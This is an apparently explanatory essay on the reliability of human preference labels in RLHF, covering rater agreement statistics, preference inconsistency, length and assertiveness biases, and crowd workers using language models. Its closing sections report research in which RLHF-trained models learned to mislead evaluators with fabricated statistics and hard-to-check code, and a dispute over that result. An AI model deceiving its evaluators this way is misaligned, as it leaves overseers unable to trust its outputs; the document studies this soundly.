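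### What a vote of three can correct

For part of the training data, several raters judged the same pair of summaries. Using the majority choice of three raters instead of one rater's choice raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

The earlier formula for agreement between two raters, q² + (1 − q)², leads to nearly the same result if every person, rater or researcher, independently picks the better summary with probability q. With q = 0.83 two people agree 72% of the time. The majority of three raters is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

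q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 0.57 + 0.35 = 0.92

The majority agrees with a researcher when both are right or both are wrong:

0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 0.78

The predicted 78% is close to the 77% observed. On this model, much of the disagreement comes from individual slips, which a vote tends to cancel. If instead 44% of pairs were obvious and the rest were decided by chance, two people would still agree 72% of the time, but voting wouldn't raise agreement at all.

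However, we can't tell from this model whether the people are right. If q were 0.17 instead of 0.83, so that everyone usually picked the worse summary, both agreement rates would be the same.

Suppose that on one pair in five, every rater has an 83% chance of choosing the worse summary because it contains a reassuring copied sentence. Two raters still agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three still agrees with a fourth rater 78% of the time. But a single rater is now right only 70% of the time instead of 83%, and a majority of three is right 75% of the time instead of 92%. On the affected pairs, voting raises the error rate from 83% for a single rater to 92% for the majority.

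Researchers who don't share the raters' error can detect it by comparing agreement rates. In this example, their agreement with individual raters would fall to 63%, while raters would still agree with one another 72% of the time, which resembles the pattern in 2019. If the researchers make the same error as the raters, they can't detect it this way.

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one choice per pair of summaries, so that the same labor covered more pairs. Collecting three choices per pair would have left a third as many pairs. Judging by how much extra comparisons improved their reward models, that would have lowered accuracy by a little under 2 points. They don't report whether cleaner labels from a vote would have made up for the loss.

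### Did better raters make the difference?

The 2020 policies started from a larger version of GPT-2 that had already learned to imitate Reddit summaries, and this imitation training alone could explain why they copied less. In 2019, adding imitation training had cut copied sentences from 71% to 6% on Reddit and from 98% to 30% on news. Raters still preferred the copying policy to the one with imitation training on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles. A policy may therefore copy little because its starting model did, whatever its raters prefer.

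Model size also mattered. The two feedback policies of 2020 learned from comparisons by the same raters, but the one with 1.3 billion parameters copied slightly more than its supervised starting model, while the one with 6.7 billion copied slightly less. The share of word pairs overlapping with the post rose from 49.0% to 53.3% for the smaller policy and fell from 48.9% to 46.0% for the larger. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), an open reproduction of the Reddit results with another family of models, also found that the gains in quality grew with model size.

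A more technical change was to the value network, which estimates during training how much reward a half-written summary will eventually receive. In 2019 it shared its parameters with the policy. Stiennon and colleagues gave it separate parameters so that its early updates couldn't damage the policy's writing. In a direct comparison, this clearly raised the reward the policy reached, with no change in the raters.

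Removing the data from raters who agreed least with the researchers, however, did not improve the reward model, and removing choices made with low confidence made it less accurate. All these raters had passed the training, so the result is not evidence against onboarding or clear instructions. It does suggest that dismissing raters mattered less than those steps, and that the reward model could average out random mistakes as long as it had enough data.

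The most direct evidence that raters' standards changed is how they scored copied text that no policy wrote. In 2019, raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the reference on 97% of posts. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues reported that this kind of copying did poorly on Reddit. In three examples they print, the post's opening sentences scored 7 out of 7 for accuracy but 3, 1 and 2 for overall quality, while the references scored 6, 6 and 7 for overall quality. The lowest score went to the opening of the 18-year-old's post, which covers the first date but leaves out his question.

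The larger 2020 reward model, trained on the new raters' choices, scored the first three sentences above the reference for 44% of posts. Changes to the policy can't explain the fall from 97% to 44%. The references can explain some of it, because the 2020 team had filtered out the shortest ones, which were usually poor. A reward model's score also only approximates a rater's choice, and 44% is not a strong rejection of copying.

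The new instructions and training therefore probably changed what raters rewarded, but it is unknown how much of the improvement in summaries they caused. To separate the causes, the team would have had to train one of its 2020 models on choices from raters managed in the old way, but it reports no such run.

### Whose standard did the raters learn?

High agreement with researchers may also mean only that raters had learned the researchers' taste. The team showed raters the answers it wanted, corrected them when they differed and let go of those who differed most, so the procedure itself produced some of the agreement. The researchers also agreed with one another more often on pairs they had discussed, at about 95%, compared with 65% on the hardest pairs and about 80% on the easiest.

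In 2019, Ziegler's team regularly judged outputs themselves to check on progress, but they felt uneasy about reporting their own judgements and published only the accuracy counts. A year later, agreement with the researchers had become the main measure of the raters' quality.

For short summaries this is defensible. Somebody has to define a good summary, and the researchers stated their definition openly, so readers can dispute it or check the published summaries against it. Agreement then measures whether raters applied the definition, which is a separate question from whether the definition is good. OpenAI made the same distinction in its announcement, saying that the method optimizes for a desired behavior but doesn't determine what that behavior should be.

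The researchers' own standard for a good summary could also be wrong. In 2019, raters preferred the opening sentences of news articles to the reference summaries, and the researchers took this as a sign of the copying shortcut. In 2020, new raters had the same preference, but the researchers found faults in the references and agreed with the raters. Some of the 2019 raters' choices on news may therefore have been sound. The case against their choices is stronger on Reddit posts, where the 2020 raters gave copied openings low scores.

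Once Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI customers' requests, a few researchers could no longer write one definition that covered every request. Stiennon and colleagues had advised against treating researchers' labels as the gold standard for tasks where people disagree about the right behavior. They recommended that developers include people from the affected groups, both as raters and in defining good behavior. Their own raters were less varied than that would require. Of the 21 who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and none was 60 or older.

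## How consistent are raters' preferences?

Two raters can disagree because they want different things, or because one of them would have answered differently an hour later. A rater may also have submitted a language model's answer instead of their own. The rate at which raters agree is a common measure of label quality, but it doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors whose rankings trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that contractors who had supplied no training data agreed about 77% of the time. These rates are close to those in the 2020 summarization project. To see how little such a figure settles, suppose that each rater leans towards one of two outputs but sometimes slips. Let a be the chance that a rater repeats their own earlier choice, and D the share of pairs on which two raters lean the same way.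 If slips are independent and equally common on every pair, then:

agreement between raters = a × D + (1 − a) × (1 − D)

Two raters who agree on 73% of pairs could have the same preference on every pair but repeat their own choices only 73% of the time. They could also always repeat their choices but have different preferences on 27% of pairs. If they repeat their choices 85% of the time, they have the same preference on about 83% of pairs. To tell these cases apart, developers have to show the same rater the same pair twice, which they rarely do.

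### Clear differences and close calls

Agreement also depends on how much the two outputs differ. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) examines pairs from the 2020 summarization data that more than one rater had judged. For a post by someone dating a married man, all 22 raters chose the same summary. For a post about a road trip across the United States, raters split 11 to 11 between two summaries with nearly the same content.

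These pairs have different effects on a reward model. If v of n raters choose a summary, the average training loss is lowest when that summary's score exceeds the other's by:

gap = ln( v ÷ (n − v) )

When raters split 11 to 11, the best gap between the scores is zero, and when they split 16 to 6, it is 0.98. When they split 22 to 0, there is no best gap, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. If the data contain only one rater's choice for an evenly split pair, that label is effectively random.

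Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest rater agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range of agreement levels, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The model trained on a range of agreement levels improved fastest and was the most accurate, while the one trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the least accurate. The two texts in a unanimous pair may differ so obviously that a model can tell which is better from crude features, and it needs some pairs that are closer in quality to learn finer distinctions.

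They also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives Kendall's tau for each model at its most accurate, with ROUGE-1 for comparison. Consistency here means factual agreement with the article.

| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Reward model, highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
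| Reward model, range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Reward model, random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The reward model that best predicted raters' choices was also best on coherence and relevance, but it did worse than ROUGE-1 on factual consistency. Gooding and Mansoor conclude that the level of agreement affects which aspects of quality a reward model learns. However, they also say their random sample was similar to the set with a range of agreement, yet the two sets gave 0.69 and 0.35 for factual consistency. Differences of this size may therefore partly reflect chance in which 2,000 comparisons went into each set. The poor results from low-agreement pairs are more convincing because they appear on nearly every measure.

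The evidence on trained summarizers is weaker. Gooding and Mansoor used each reward model to train a small summarizer and measured the results with ROUGE alone. Scores were again highest with the reward model trained on a range of agreement levels and lowest with the one trained on low-agreement pairs. The model trained on high-agreement pairs did not increase ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L. ROUGE predicted raters' choices poorly in 2020, so these scores don't show which summaries people would prefer.

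Even so, developers have reason not to select data only for high agreement. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that a program could generate and label the easy pairs, such as a good summary and an ungrammatical one, and leave the closer comparisons to people. They also cite a 2022 Anthropic project in which agreement between researchers and crowd workers was low and did not reliably indicate the quality of the conversations.

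### When more than one answer is right

Raters may also disagree because a question has several good answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of the question of when Malaysia became independent in *Hidden Consensus*. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Either date can be right, depending on what the person asking means.

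Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer the answer that gives 1957. A reward model fitted to their individual choices would score that answer 0.2 points higher, which reflects the nearly even split. If the developer instead labels the comparison by the majority vote of 101 raters, that answer wins about 84% of the time, and the label doesn't show how close the vote was. Voting corrects raters' random mistakes, but here it hides a real difference in what people prefer.

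Policy training can then remove the minority's answer even if the reward model records the split correctly. With the penalty weight β at 0.05, as in the 2020 experiment, a reward gap of 0.2 makes the ideal policy e^4, or about 55, times as likely to answer 1957 as the alternative, if both answers start equally probable.

Chua and colleagues tested whether people accept several answers to the same question. They collected recurring topics from Malaysian online discussions, used a language model to turn them into prompts about religion, language, work and other contested subjects, and had three language models answer each prompt. Each of the 107 prompts went to three of 20 Malaysian participants, who marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants.

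For example, all three participants accepted an answer that gave practical advice about a village proverb. Two of them also accepted an answer that interpreted the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. A developer who kept only the most widely accepted answer would discard the second.

The 79% is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each participant had accepted answers at random at that rate, a given answer would have won at least two of three votes with probability:

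0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 0.72

At least two of the three answers would then have reached a majority on about 80% of prompts, almost exactly the observed share. Chance would also have produced two or more unanimously accepted answers on about 18% of prompts, against an observed 21.5%. The reasons participants gave suggest that they didn't choose at random. But we can't tell from the counts whether the prompts had several valid readings or participants were generally willing to accept answers, so the case for valid disagreement depends on the written reasons.

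A person can also accept two answers and still prefer one. Chua and colleagues did not ask for preferences, so their study doesn't show how participants would have chosen in a comparison. The annotators hired by Zhang and colleagues consistently leaned in opposite directions when they compared summaries, which is more direct evidence of lasting differences in taste.

### Does the same rater give the same answer twice?

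*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some recorded answers express no stable preference. It draws on survey research, including a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially unrelated answers when an interviewer repeated a political question months later. The paper distinguishes people who have no opinion but answer anyway from people who form one on the spot, influenced by the wording or by whatever comes to mind.

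Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets. In PRISM, people talk with language models and rate the answers from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, raters score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. To find similar prompts, the researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), then calculated the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They treated two prompts as similar if this value was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair of similar prompts as a conflict if the same rater's scores for them differed by 15 points or more.

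By Ghafouri and colleagues' count, the median rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of the similar pairs they had scored in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. They conclude that the typical rater is routinely inconsistent, not just an unreliable few. The figures are weak support for that conclusion because many of the changes in score have a good explanation.

The similarity test compares prompts, although PRISM participants rate answers. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) explain that each participant writes a prompt and then rates up to four answers to it on the same screen. Two ratings for the same prompt may therefore belong to different answers, and a rater who scores a good answer 80 and a poor one 50 is doing what the task requires.

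Most of the PRISM conflicts probably have this explanation. In their main results, Ghafouri and colleagues report only 683 candidate pairs and 136 conflicts, a rate of 20%. In an appendix, they report that about 27% of PRISM raters had at least one conflict in an earlier version of the analysis. If that figure refers to the same pairs, the median rater had no conflicts. The 56.4% seems to come from a much larger set of 43,933 pairs, also in the appendix. Bakshi and colleagues count 7,990 opening screens with two to four answers each, which would give at most 47,940 pairs of answers to the same prompt, close to the size of the larger set.

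Even in the smaller set, 135 of the 136 conflicts involve the same prompt, but only 65 involve the same answer. The 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were all identical are better evidence of inconsistency. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, and another gave the same correct explanation of the rules of geocaching scores of 89 and 15. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how often raters scored identical items consistently, so we can't calculate a rate of inconsistency from the 44 cases.

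The surrounding conversation may justify some of these changes too. Ghafouri and colleagues note that PRISM ratings can reflect a whole conversation. For example, one repeated reply begins "You're welcome!" and could suit one conversation better than another. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as no real opinion, mostly because they could imagine no reason to prefer one score over another, and they acknowledge that this was an interpretation.

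PluriHarms has only seven similar pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of these to be the same request in different words. The other four differ in ways that should affect the score. For instance, one prompt asks how a school records grades, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about pupils, so a rater can find the second more harmful without being inconsistent.

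The appendix tables make it possible to separate these cases. About 106 of the 240 conflicts are differences of more than 15 points in the direction that Ghafouri and colleagues expected. Another 82 or so are between differently worded versions of the same request, and 31 go against the expected direction. The remaining conflicts may be gaps of exactly 15 points, which the two counts treat differently. This calculation uses the appendix's definitions because the main text's definitions leave some possible scores without a category.

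For the three pairs judged equivalent, raters' scores differed by at most 15 points in 71% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. Those larger gaps and the ones in the wrong direction total 78 clear inconsistencies among 673 pairs of scores, or 11.6%. This estimate is more reliable than "a third", but seven pairs of prompts are too few to generalize from.

Even the 11.6% includes some debatable cases. The most extreme was a pair of requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one rater scored 100 and 0. The averages across all raters were 80 and 65. Many raters apparently saw a difference between the two wordings, so a smaller gap in one rater's scores may not be a mistake.

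Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the result. For each rater, they calculated the ratio of score variation within a theme to score variation across randomly chosen prompts. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Excluding the less consistent raters changed the majority's harmful-or-harmless verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

But this ratio measures variation between different prompts, not between repeated answers to the same one. A rater who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones within a theme would also have a high ratio. The result therefore shows that excluding raters by this measure can change the labels, but not that it improves them. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so a developer could not use them to screen raters in advance.

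These findings bear only indirectly on the comparisons used for summarization, because a rater's scores on a scale can shift between sessions even when the rater would always choose the same one of two outputs. Ziegler and colleagues had already found absolute ratings inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences in many comparisons where the outputs clearly differ in quality. They are more concerned with contested questions, such as whether a neutral answer about a controversial celebrity is balanced or evasive.

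Showing raters some comparisons twice would directly measure their consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of items for each rater, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats would expose random or changeable answers, but they wouldn't catch a rater who follows the same bad rule every time.

### What a single reward number assumes

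Reward models also assume that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed this assumption in 1959, and it is now called Luce's choice axiom.

Suppose people choose equally often between answers A and B, and also between B and a near-copy of A. The axiom predicts that when all three answers are offered together, each will get a third of the choices. But people who like A's approach may divide between A and its copy, leaving B with half.

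When raters compare two answers at a time, the axiom implies that odds multiply. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A should beat C by 6 to 1. Any system that gives each option a single score and converts score gaps to log-odds must follow this rule. Such systems include reward models, which score answers, and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which scores language models.

Bakshi and colleagues tested the rule on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. In votes with a clear winner, the larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller one 64.7% of the time, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. To measure the pattern across all models, they added a multiplier k:

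log odds(A beats B) = k × (score of A − score of B)

The multiplier k, set to 1 for unrelated models, was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes in one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. At k = 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the multipliers were also above 1, at 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17 respectively.

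One explanation is that similar answers share the features that appeal to some voters and put off others. These shared features cancel out in a comparison, so the few remaining differences decide it more reliably. If ρ is the correlation between the random parts of two answers' appeal, and unrelated answers have a correlation of zero, a simple model gives:

k = 1 ÷ √(1 − ρ)

A multiplier of 1.37 then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47. But the votes don't show whether the similarity affects each choice or whether the pattern comes from combining people with different tastes.

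Chatbot Arena shows only two answers at a time, so it can't test how a third would affect the choice between them. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with four language models as judges. When they replaced an unrelated third answer with a near-copy of answer A, the odds that the judges chose answer B over A rose by about 11% across all prompts. Within individual prompts, the average rise was only about 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Evidence from people is more limited, with PRISM's human ratings showing a clear shift in the expected direction for only one pair of closely related models.

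These failures affect the size of the gaps between scores much more than their order. After Bakshi and colleagues corrected for related models, the Chatbot Arena ranking had a correlation of 0.9999 with the original. More flexible scoring methods, which allow A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, predicted new votes hardly any better. A single score per model therefore seems good enough for ranking language models, but less reliable for predicting how often a new version will beat the previous one.

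A reward model might have the same weakness when it compares two outputs from one policy, which are often near-copies. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 177,467 comparisons released from the 2020 summarization project. They found a multiplier of 1.17 for two summaries by the same policy, but 1.02 in the training data alone, with a margin of error that includes 1. The multiplier also fell as the summaries became more alike, the opposite of the Chatbot Arena pattern. They consider the result inconclusive.

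Even a true multiplier of 1.17 would have a modest effect. A gap of one reward point would mean that 76% of raters, not 73%, preferred the higher-scored summary. Best-of-N selection would not change, because it depends only on the order of the scores. In reinforcement learning, the reward would be too small relative to the KL penalty, as if the developer had set β 17% too high.

More generally, one number can't show why raters split. If 60% of choices favour one answer, every rater may lean slightly towards it, or 60% of raters may strongly prefer it while the rest strongly prefer the other. The reward model learns the same reward gap of 0.4 in both cases. A developer needs to know which raters made which choices before deciding whether different users should get different answers.

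### When workers use a language model

All of this assumes that raters make their own judgements. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize research abstracts. They estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognize machine-written text.

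A follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), estimated that about 30% of workers used language models when given no instructions about them. Asking workers not to use the models and making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. But summaries by workers asked not to use a model contained fewer of the key terms, so preventing model use may make the summaries less informative.

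Both studies are about writing, so they are most relevant to the examples that models imitate. Choosing between two short summaries takes less effort than writing one, so raters have less reason to use a language model for it. We therefore can't infer from the studies' estimates what share of preference comparisons come from a language model. Raters are unlikely to have used one for the comparisons from 2019 and 2020, since they had no widely available chatbot to consult.

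If some supposedly human labels came from a language model, they would not necessarily make a policy worse. Lee and colleagues found that preferences from a language model trained a summarizer about as well as human preferences did. The greater risk is to experiments that compare human with AI feedback, because such labels would make the two methods look more alike than they are.

Raters' undisclosed use of language models could also inflate agreement rates. Suppose that one third of raters copy their choices from the same model, which always gives the same answer to a given comparison. In one out of nine randomly chosen pairs of raters, both would be copying the model and would therefore agree. If all other pairs agreed 73% of the time, overall agreement would rise to 76%, even though fewer people were using their own judgement. Raters who copied would also pass a test that repeats a comparison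 later, because the model would give the same answer again.

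## What do raters reward besides quality?

Collecting more labels reduces the effect of raters' random mistakes, but it does not remove a mistake that most raters share. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Increasing the number of such comparisons from 100 to 10,000 cuts the standard error of the estimated rate from about 5 percentage points to about 0.5, but raters still choose the longer answer 60% of the time.

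A reward model trained on these choices also learns the bias, and policy training can then make the biased behavior routine, much as it did with copying in 2019.

### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from preference training came from longer outputs. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models by reinforcement learning, using reward models fitted to three sets of comparisons. The first was WebGPT's human comparisons. The second came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more upvotes as preferred. The third, RLCD, needed no judges because a model wrote the worse answer in each pair after an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

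They sorted outputs into groups 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each group:

non-length gain = sum over groups of w × (average reward after training − average reward before)

Here w is the group's share of all outputs. Suppose short answers score 0 and long answers score 1, both before and after training, and training raises the share of long answers from 10% to 90%. The average reward rises by 0.8, but the non-length gain is zero.

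They also replaced the reward model with a score for length alone, which peaks at a target length L:

R = 1 − | length ÷ L − 1 |

A further comparison used the longest of eight answers drawn from the starting model. Simulated raters built on OpenAI's models compared each policy's answers with the starting model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
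| Average length after, learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Preferred to starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Preferred to starting model, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Preferred to starting model, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

According to these judges, a program that counts tokens did as well as a reward model trained on preferences. Differences of 1 or 2 points could be due to chance, since each dataset had 500 test prompts.

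The judges' preference for longer answers can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length averaged only 118 tokens, about half as many as the policy trained on the learned reward. Choosing the longest of eight answers raised the average to 141 tokens but brought no improvement. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty caused much of the improvement. Repetitive padding is improbable under the starting model, so the penalty may lead the policy to lengthen its answers with detail instead.

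The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because training lengthened the answers so much that few could be compared with earlier answers of the same length. In a run with three times the KL penalty, answers stayed close to their earlier length, and the share not due to length was 15%. Length also mattered less in the 2020 summarization experiment, where it explained about a third of the larger feedback policy's lead over imitation.

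Raters' preference for longer answers was mild. In the WebGPT data, they chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. But when the reward model scored eight answers to the same question, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with their length. If both are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of r means that the longer of two answers gets the higher score with probability:

½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

For r = 0.72 this is about 76%, so the reward model relied on length far more than the raters had. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how reward models learn. Most comparisons were hard, and the model's scores for the two answers stayed close. It became confident mainly on pairs where the longer answer had won, and the vast majority of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter one had.

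### Remedies for length

An obvious remedy is to balance the training data. At each length difference, Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until the longer answer won half the time. This worked well on Stack Exchange, where the new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before any training, and the simulated judges preferred them to the standard policy's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data predicted only 52.6% of choices, hardly better than guessing. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.62, and the policy trained on it won only 44% of comparisons with the standard one.

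Another remedy added artificial pairs in which a rejected answer to the question was labeled better than a good answer to a different question. This trains the reward model to favor answers that fit the question. On WebGPT, it halved the correlation between reward and length, to 0.35, without reducing accuracy. The resulting policy averaged 139 tokens instead of 230 and won 49% of comparisons with the standard policy, so it avoided about 70% of the length that standard training adds, with no measurable loss in quality. But on RLCD, the same method made answers longer, and the judges liked them less.

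Subtracting a length penalty from the reward was less reliable. Training failed on two of the three datasets, and on the third, RLCD, the policy won only 44% of comparisons with the standard policy. Every remedy that Singhal and colleagues tried either failed or did worse than standard training on at least one dataset. Developers therefore have to check the result by comparing answers of similar length, whatever they did during training.

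### Confident writing

A confident tone can cause raters to miss errors, which makes its effect harder to measure than that of length. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first looked at which errors affect an overall rating. They collected news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers from four models, along with human-written references. One group of crowd workers checked each text for ten kinds of error, and another rated its overall quality from 1 to 5.

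Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. False statements lowered it much less, as did statements that misrepresented the request, which in summarization includes the article. The regression may understate the penalty for false statements, because it relies on crowd workers to mark the errors, and they missed many. A rater who overlooks an error can't penalize it, so the small penalty doesn't show that raters care little about truth.

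A second experiment tested whether tone affects which errors people notice. Hosking and colleagues gave five models a hidden instruction to write cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language. Crowd workers again marked errors, and the researchers checked 300 texts themselves. The table shows the percentage of texts that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

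| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 |

Crowd workers marked about 57% as many of the cautious texts as the researchers did, but only 9% as many of the authoritative ones. For the other three versions the figure was between 20% and 24%, so complexity made little difference. The researchers knew what they were testing. Their percentages also rest on about 60 texts per version, so each could easily be off by 5 points, but errors of that size could not close the gap between the two groups on authoritative texts.

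The way Hosking and colleagues combined judgements may have made the crowd workers look worse. They took the most common of the four judgements on each text, averaging ties, so an error that only one worker noticed did not count.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings, so a reward model could easily learn to favour it. The evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive is weak. Llama 2, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning on such preferences, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality ratings. But the models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

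### Would experts or separate questions help?

Asking raters about accuracy separately changes their overall judgement. When workers checked for specific errors before rating quality, their ratings were more closely related to nearly every kind of error. This addresses the low weight that raters give to facts, but it doesn't ensure that they notice errors. The crowd workers who missed most of the factual errors had been asked about them directly and told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

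They probably spent too little time to do so. Checking two texts for seven kinds of error paid £0.60, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes on the task.

The researchers found about five times as many factual errors as the raters did in the texts written without a special instruction, and eleven times as many in the authoritative ones. This is the best measure here of what careful, expert reading adds, though it doesn't separate the effect of expertise from the effects of time and motivation. Hosking and colleagues suggest selecting trained, motivated raters, much as the 2020 summarization team did. Each label would cost more, but buying more hurried labels would not correct the bias.

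### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

If raters accept wrong answers that sound right, a model trained on their judgments may learn to produce them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

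For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, a specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded the policy if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, which resembled the checks people had made in a pilot study. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

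The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They had 3 minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or 10 minutes to judge a program, which they could run. They earned more when they were right.

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after (%) | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
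| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after (%) | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

True correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort as before, since readers used the full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The trained policy invented more plausible evidence and stopped contradicting itself. In one answer about open-access journals, it supported the wrong choice with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. Its programs used fewer functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first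 test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

### A disputed result

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll tried to reproduce this experiment and questioned what it shows. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), a blog post for the machine learning conference ICLR, they report that the code had cut the reading passages to a small fraction of their length during training. According to GPT-4o, about 86 to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the policy usually had no way to determine the right answer. The reward model received no passage at all, so it could not have checked whether an answer was right.

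They then gave the full passage to both models and repeated the training with the general reward. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to 50%. They also switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. When they kept these changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests access to the passage produced most of the gain.

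The original team's reply appears in the LessWrong version of the post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*. They say that many developers have to shorten texts to save computing power, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. This comparison goes too far, because a hurried rater can still search the article for a suspicious quotation, but the reward model didn't have the article. The reward models for Reddit summaries received each Reddit post in full.

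Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether the corrected policy's remaining mistakes were more convincing than before. If they were as convincing as the original trained policy's mistakes, evaluators would accept 70% of the 28% of answers that were wrong, or about 20% of all answers. In the original experiment, that share rose from about 22% before training to 35% after. Higher accuracy could therefore outweigh greater persuasiveness, although readers would be less likely to catch any remaining error they came across.

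The result for programs is less affected. The code also cut about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics write in the LessWrong version that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they object that the experiment doesn't show how strong it is in ordinary training.

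### More time, critiques and lie detectors

Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so they can't say how much extra time would have helped. The specific reward model was trained on judgements made without a time limit, yet using it as the reward led to the largest rise in evaluators' errors. This doesn't prove that extra time is useless, because the reward model had no access to the passage those judgements depended on.

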